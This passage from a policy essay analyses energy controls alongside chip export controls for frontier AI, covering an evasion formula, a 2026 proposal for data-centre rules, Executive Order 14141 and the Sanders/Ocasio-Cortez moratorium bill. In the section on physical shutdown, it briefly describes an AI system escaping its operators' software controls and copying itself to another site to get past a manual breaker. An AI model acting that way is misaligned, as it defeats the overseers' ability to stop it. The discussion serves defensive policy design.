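| Chinese company building in the United States | Mostly don't apply, even under the November 2026 rule | Applies |

Energy and chip controls together would reach more developers than either would alone. But each developer faces only one of them, so a developer that got past that control would not have to get past the other.

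The United States could make energy and chip controls overlap by requiring a licence for large chip purchases at home. Other countries could also adopt their own energy controls. If Malaysia compared its data centers' power use with the chips their operators declared, a landlord hiding smuggled servers would have to deceive both BIS and the Malaysian authorities. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement could encourage such checks by making them a condition of importing advanced chips.

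### A worked example with invented numbers

Where both controls do apply, a short formula shows how much a second one adds. Let q be the share of evaders who are beyond both controls, perhaps because they already own enough chips and live in a country that restricts neither input. Let a be the chance that one of the others gets past the chip controls, and b the chance of getting past the energy controls. If the two chances are independent, the share of evaders who succeed is

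Total evasion = q + (1 − q) × a × b

The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured any of these quantities. The assumed values are 0.1 for q, 0.2 for a and 0.6 for b, which makes the energy control three times as easy to get past as the chip control.

| Controls | Calculation | Evaders who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls alone | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 | 28% |
| Chip controls and the energy control | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 20.8% |
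| Chip controls that let half as many through, with no energy control | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 | 19% |
| The improved chip controls and the energy control | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 15.4% |

Adding an energy control that 60% of evaders get past would reduce the overall failure rate to 60% of what it is with chip controls alone. That helps slightly less than halving the failure rate of the chip controls, but more than cutting it by a quarter. In general, adding a second control helps more than improving the first if the share of evaders who get past the second is smaller than the fraction of the first control's failure rate that would remain after the improvement.

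The case for adding an energy control also depends on how its cost compares with that of better chip enforcement. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators detect only about a quarter of chip smuggling, so improving enforcement may still be fairly cheap. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already made the easy improvements, an energy control might be the cheaper way to stop the next evader.

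Neither option affects evaders who are beyond both controls. If q were 0.5, total evasion would be 60% with chip controls alone. Adding the energy control would lower it to 56%, and halving a instead would lower it to 55%. As better algorithms let developers train capable models on fewer chips, q will probably rise, and both controls will lose value.

### When the same evader beats both

The formula is reliable only if passing one control is independent of passing the other. The value of b should be the chance of passing the energy control among those who have already passed the chip control, and they are unlikely to be typical evaders. If 90% of them can also get power, total evasion is 26.2%. The energy control then adds almost nothing, even if it stops many of the people whom the chip control would have stopped anyway.

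A developer that can evade one of these controls is likely to be able to evade the other. A company that can pay double for smuggled chips can also pay extra for generators. A small training run needs fewer chips and less power, so a developer that trains efficiently is harder to detect through either. A government that wants a company's models may protect it from both chip and energy regulators, and the Justice Department has already tried to end a pollution lawsuit against xAI.

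Developers who evade a chip control should be less likely to evade an energy control as well if their projects are large. A developer assembling 100,000 smuggled chips in one place would need well over 100 MW, and the more chips it bought, the more conspicuous its power supply would be. If only 30% of those who evaded the chip control could also evade the energy control, the share evading both would fall to 15.4%. An energy control therefore looks most useful against a large project in a country willing to enforce it.

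The controls can also affect each other. If an American energy control drove developers to build in countries where smuggling is easier, a would rise. With b at 0.6, the energy control would have no net benefit once a reached 1/3, because 1/3 × 0.6 is 0.2, the same result as with chip controls alone.

Sharing information has the opposite effect. Suppose BIS checked whether buyers had enough electricity for the chips they ordered, and this cut a from 0.2 to 0.15. Total evasion would fall to 23.5% without anyone losing power, and to 18.1% if the energy control also applied. That is slightly better than halving a, so helping chip investigators may account for much of an energy control's value.

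The formula also leaves out time. Energy controls mostly cause delay, and two delays don't necessarily add up. If smuggled chips take a year to arrive and a gas plant takes a year to build, a developer can arrange both at once and lose one year in total. A second control adds delay only when getting around it takes longer than getting around the first, or when the developer doesn't learn about it until the chips are already in storage.

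### What an energy control could include

A 2026 proposal would use energy controls on frontier AI to supplement chip controls, not replace them. Its rules would cover a data center from its first application to an emergency shutdown.

The rules would first apply when a large site requests a grid connection. The operator would have to disclose who owns it, who its main customers are, and whether the site will train frontier models, serve them to users or do ordinary cloud work. It would also have to explain who can use the site's computing power from abroad, how it would shut the site down, and whether backup generators could keep the site running through a power cut. Standard forms and confidential reporting would keep the burden low for most applicants.

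Someone then has to check the answers, and the author doesn't want utilities to judge AI models. A utility could instead wait for a certificate from an AI safety or cybersecurity agency, just as it often waits for a building or fire inspector's approval before it switches on a new building. American power companies already follow mandatory cybersecurity standards, so they are familiar with security audits, although those standards protect the grid and not AI models.

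Access to power would depend on compliance. Refusing a connection is the most severe option, but a regulator could also limit a site's capacity, move it down the queue or delay an expansion. A site that complied might get a firm supply, while one that didn't would be among the first to lose power in a shortage. These smaller penalties are easier to use than a refusal. They would matter less to a developer with its own generators, and a developer already waiting years for a connection might leave the queue.

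The duties would continue after the site opened. Operators would report new chips, major customers and backup generators, and auditors would check that the site's work still matched the original declaration. This matters because a data center can become more dangerous without changing physically, for example when its owner installs a more capable model or rents the building to someone else.

In an emergency, a designated authority could order a particular site to cut its power use. The author wants this power to come with evidence requirements, time limits, written records and a review afterwards. Utilities in California already switch off power lines in dangerous weather to prevent wildfires, and some local officials can disconnect a building that threatens lives. The danger there comes from the electricity or the building, and officials can usually see it. An official deciding whether a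 data center is behind a cyberattack would have much less evidence.

The author also wants physical controls that work when software fails. Data centers usually have emergency switches and manual breakers to protect staff from fire and electric shock. These could help stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' software controls, since it would still need electricity, cooling and people willing to restart the machines. The argument for independence is stronger here than for human evaders, because skill at defeating software doesn't help an AI system close a breaker by hand.

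Some shutdown equipment is connected to computers and can be hacked. The TRITON malware, which investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, attacked the system designed to shut the plant down safely. A manual breaker avoids that weakness, but it won't stop a model that has already copied itself to another site. Staff would also have to keep backup generators and batteries from taking over automatically.

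For sites off the grid, regulators could review large private power plants for AI safety and apply emergency orders to the operator's own generators. They could also extend the rules to batteries, fuel contracts and private power lines. Without these measures, developers could avoid most of the proposal by leaving the grid, but the measures also need more new law than any other part of it.

The author admits that electricity is less concentrated than chips and that developers could evade controls by moving, splitting their work among sites or disguising it as ordinary cloud computing. Legislators might also weaken the rules until they had little effect, for example by setting thresholds too high or exempting existing companies. The author recommends studying the options before choosing a policy. That seems right, since the proposal gives no megawatt threshold, cost estimate or draft law to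 test.

### The federal land order of January 2025

President Biden tried to attach AI safety conditions to data center sites through Executive Order 14141, signed on 14 January 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), required the defense and energy secretaries each to look for at least three sites on federal land where private companies could build frontier AI data centers. In return for land, faster permits and help with grid connections, the companies would have to accept conditions in their leases.

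Several of these conditions concerned AI directly. Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned to do. Operators had to follow security standards that covered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models at the site. Finally, they had to report their investors, and the two secretaries could exclude any investor on national security grounds.

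Other conditions served different aims. A company had to arrange enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour, pay the full cost of its grid upgrades, and plan to offer spare computing to small firms. It also had to use some American-made chips, or have a plan to start using them.

A lease of federal land avoids one of the main legal problems with energy controls, because a landlord has more freedom than a permit official to set conditions about AI. It can also cover a site that generates its own electricity, because the land is federal whether or not the site uses the grid.

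The order also defined a frontier data center as one that could develop a model at or near the state of the art within a reasonable time, instead of setting a fixed megawatt threshold. This definition stays current as models improve, but a regulator would have to know what the best models need. Until Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026, officials would probably have looked for much larger sites than necessary.

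The order's biggest weakness was that developers didn't have to take part. A company that disliked the terms could build on private land in Texas with gas turbines, and the clean power requirement gave it a strong reason to do so. Developers who signed only had to cooperate with evaluations, and the order gave the AI Safety Institute no power to stop a model that performed badly.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, about three weeks after the deadline for choosing the winning companies. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), the order that replaced it, still offers federal land for AI data centers and adds loans, grants and tax incentives for projects above 100 MW. It drops the earlier order's safety conditions, including the model evaluations.

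The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system of chip licences, in the same week as the land order. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule too. The two policies relied on different laws and agencies, but a change of president ended both. Keeping chip and energy controls independent adds little protection if the same president can remove them, so a durable combination would need an act of Congress.

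### A construction halt joined to a chip export ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed such an act. Sanders introduced the Senate version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States and ban chip exports to countries without comparable safeguards.

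A site counts as an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its size. It also counts if its capacity or peak load is above 20 MW and it has either liquid cooling or racks that can receive at least 20 kW each. Two of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 systems in one rack draw 20.4 kW, and a GB200 rack draws 132 kW, so almost any modern AI site above 20 MW would qualify.

The second test applies regardless of what the computers are used for. El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer that the US government uses to simulate nuclear weapons, draws about 30 MW. The bill has no exception for government research, so the halt would appear to prevent upgrades to El Capitan.

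The first test has the opposite problem, because the bill doesn't define "at scale". A training run of 10^26 operations can fit under 20 MW, so a developer could build a 16 MW cluster during the moratorium if a court read the phrase narrowly. If the court read it broadly, a hospital that runs a diagnostic model for many patients might need to prove that it isn't covered.

The definition handles on-site power well because it counts a site's capacity or load wherever the electricity comes from, so a developer can't avoid it by leaving the grid. It also combines connected sites under common control, which would stop a company from dividing one campus among several subsidiaries. It is less clear whether distant buildings linked by fibre-optic cable would count as connected.

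Existing data centers could keep running. The bill doesn't allow anyone to cut their power, and that ability is what makes energy controls a good complement to chip controls. The bill could still limit existing sites through its ban on "upgrading", another term it doesn't define. If replacing old chips counts as an upgrade, these sites would stay roughly as they are. If it doesn't, more efficient chips could let them double their computing in about two years without using more electricity.

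To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that meet a long list of conditions.

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and effective.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth that AI companies create.
- New data centers don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
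- Affected communities can approve or reject each new site.
- New sites receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

One of these laws must also expressly end the moratorium. In practice, only this condition matters, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting the others. The safety condition also covers only released products, so a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing models.

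The energy secretary could enforce the halt with subpoenas, written questions and inspections, and could make future permits depend on compliance. These are strong powers for gathering information, and inspectors would presumably have to look inside a site to decide whether it ran AI at scale. But the bill sets no fine for building illegally, and threatening to withhold future permits has less force while new AI data centers are banned. The government would therefore probably have to ask a court to stop illegal construction.

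Each quarter, the department would publish a report on every AI data center, covering 11 subjects that include water, emissions, noise, wages and energy use. The report would not have to include the number of chips, the names of customers or the models trained there. Adding those three items would make the bill much more useful for checking chip controls, and would burden operators much less than a construction ban.

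The export ban is broader than any current chip rule. It covers semiconductors, computers, networking equipment and data storage for use in AI data centers or in running AI at scale. A country could receive these goods only if its laws were comparable to those that would end the moratorium, presumably including laws on sharing wealth and union jobs. Probably no country has all of these laws, so the ban would apply to Britain and Japan as well as China.

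Senator Bernie Sanders's office argues in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the export ban would prevent a global race to build dangerous AI. The ban would address a weakness in a national construction halt, which is that developers could build abroad instead. An American developer that couldn't build in Ohio would also find it hard to equip a new site in Johor, so it would face two controls where the present rules usually impose one. It could still rent foreign data centers that already had chips.

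### The bill's prospects

Both versions of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act went to committee (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The House version had nine cosponsors besides Ocasio-Cortez when she introduced it in June (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Associated Press had called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). In July a House committee was preparing to vote on other data center bills but not on a moratorium (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

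The November midterm elections improved the bill's chances. Democrats won both chambers, and on 17 November a group of current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). One of them, Jim McGovern, is the senior Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor. The Republican senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

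The bill is still unlikely to pass soon. If it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump supports building more data centers and would probably veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Congress has shown more interest in who pays for the power. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on a bill that would speed up federal permits and make data centers cover the grid costs they cause. Another bill, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require data centers to have their own source of power. That might protect household energy bills, but it would move AI sites away from the utilities that an energy control would rely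 on. Legislators who want to protect households and keep an energy control workable would have to write rules for on-site power at the same time.

### Objections and replies

Critics of energy controls expect developers to move abroad, as Bitcoin miners did when China cut off their power. Export controls on chips could partly prevent this, because a developer that leaves the United States still needs American chips. But the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to refuse licenses to American companies building overseas, and it currently exempts them from some requirements. Energy and chip controls together could probably keep a large new site from opening abroad for a few years, but they wouldn't stop a company from moving smaller projects to existing data centers there.

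A megawatt threshold also covers many computers that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Under the moratorium bill, an ordinary cloud company could lose years of growth because its racks were dense. A regulator could limit the damage by following Heim and Koessler's advice to use a threshold only to decide whom to examine, so that a company covered by mistake would face only a few days of paperwork.

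Utilities and energy regulators know little about AI, so the usual proposal is to divide the work. Under the 2025 land order, for example, the energy and defense departments would have managed the sites while the AI Safety Institute studied the models. This arrangement is sensible, but it depends on a competent AI agency with legal authority to decide which projects are dangerous. Such an agency could order a developer to stop without involving a utility, so the energy control would matter mainly when a developer refused to obey or hid what it was doing.

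Some people may worry more about abuse than incompetence. An official who could cut off both chips and power might punish a company whose models criticised the government, or demand favours from one that needed a power connection. Customer lists could expose journalists or opposition groups. The land order let two cabinet secretaries exclude investors whenever they thought national security required it, and a less scrupulous government could have used that clause against its opponents.

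Court review, published reasons and automatic time limits would reduce this risk. Giving the two controls to separate agencies would also help, because no single official could then use both against one company. But these protections take time, and an emergency order is of little use if it has to wait a month for a judge. A reasonable compromise would let officials act immediately for a few days, then require a court to approve any extension. Refusing a new connection is rarely urgent, so the developer could have a full hearing first.

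The objection involving the most immediate harm to people is that hospitals, banks and emergency services depend on the same data centers as AI. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that even a construction halt would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The coalition represents companies that would lose money, and a halt would leave existing services running. But demand is growing quickly, so a long halt could make computing scarce and expensive, and hospitals would have trouble outbidding AI companies for it.

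An emergency power cut is more dangerous because it affects services already in use. Supporters reply that operators can decide in advance which work can stop. Google has agreed with American utilities to reduce its data centers' demand by up to 1 GW at critical times, which suggests that a large company can identify work that can wait. But Google chose that work itself and expected to keep control of the rest. An operator facing a compulsory shutdown would have a reason to call everything essential, or to run a hospital's software beside a training run to deter a power cut. Regulators could require large training clusters to have their own breakers and ban essential services from them. Meeting these requirements would cost much less before a data center is built than afterwards.
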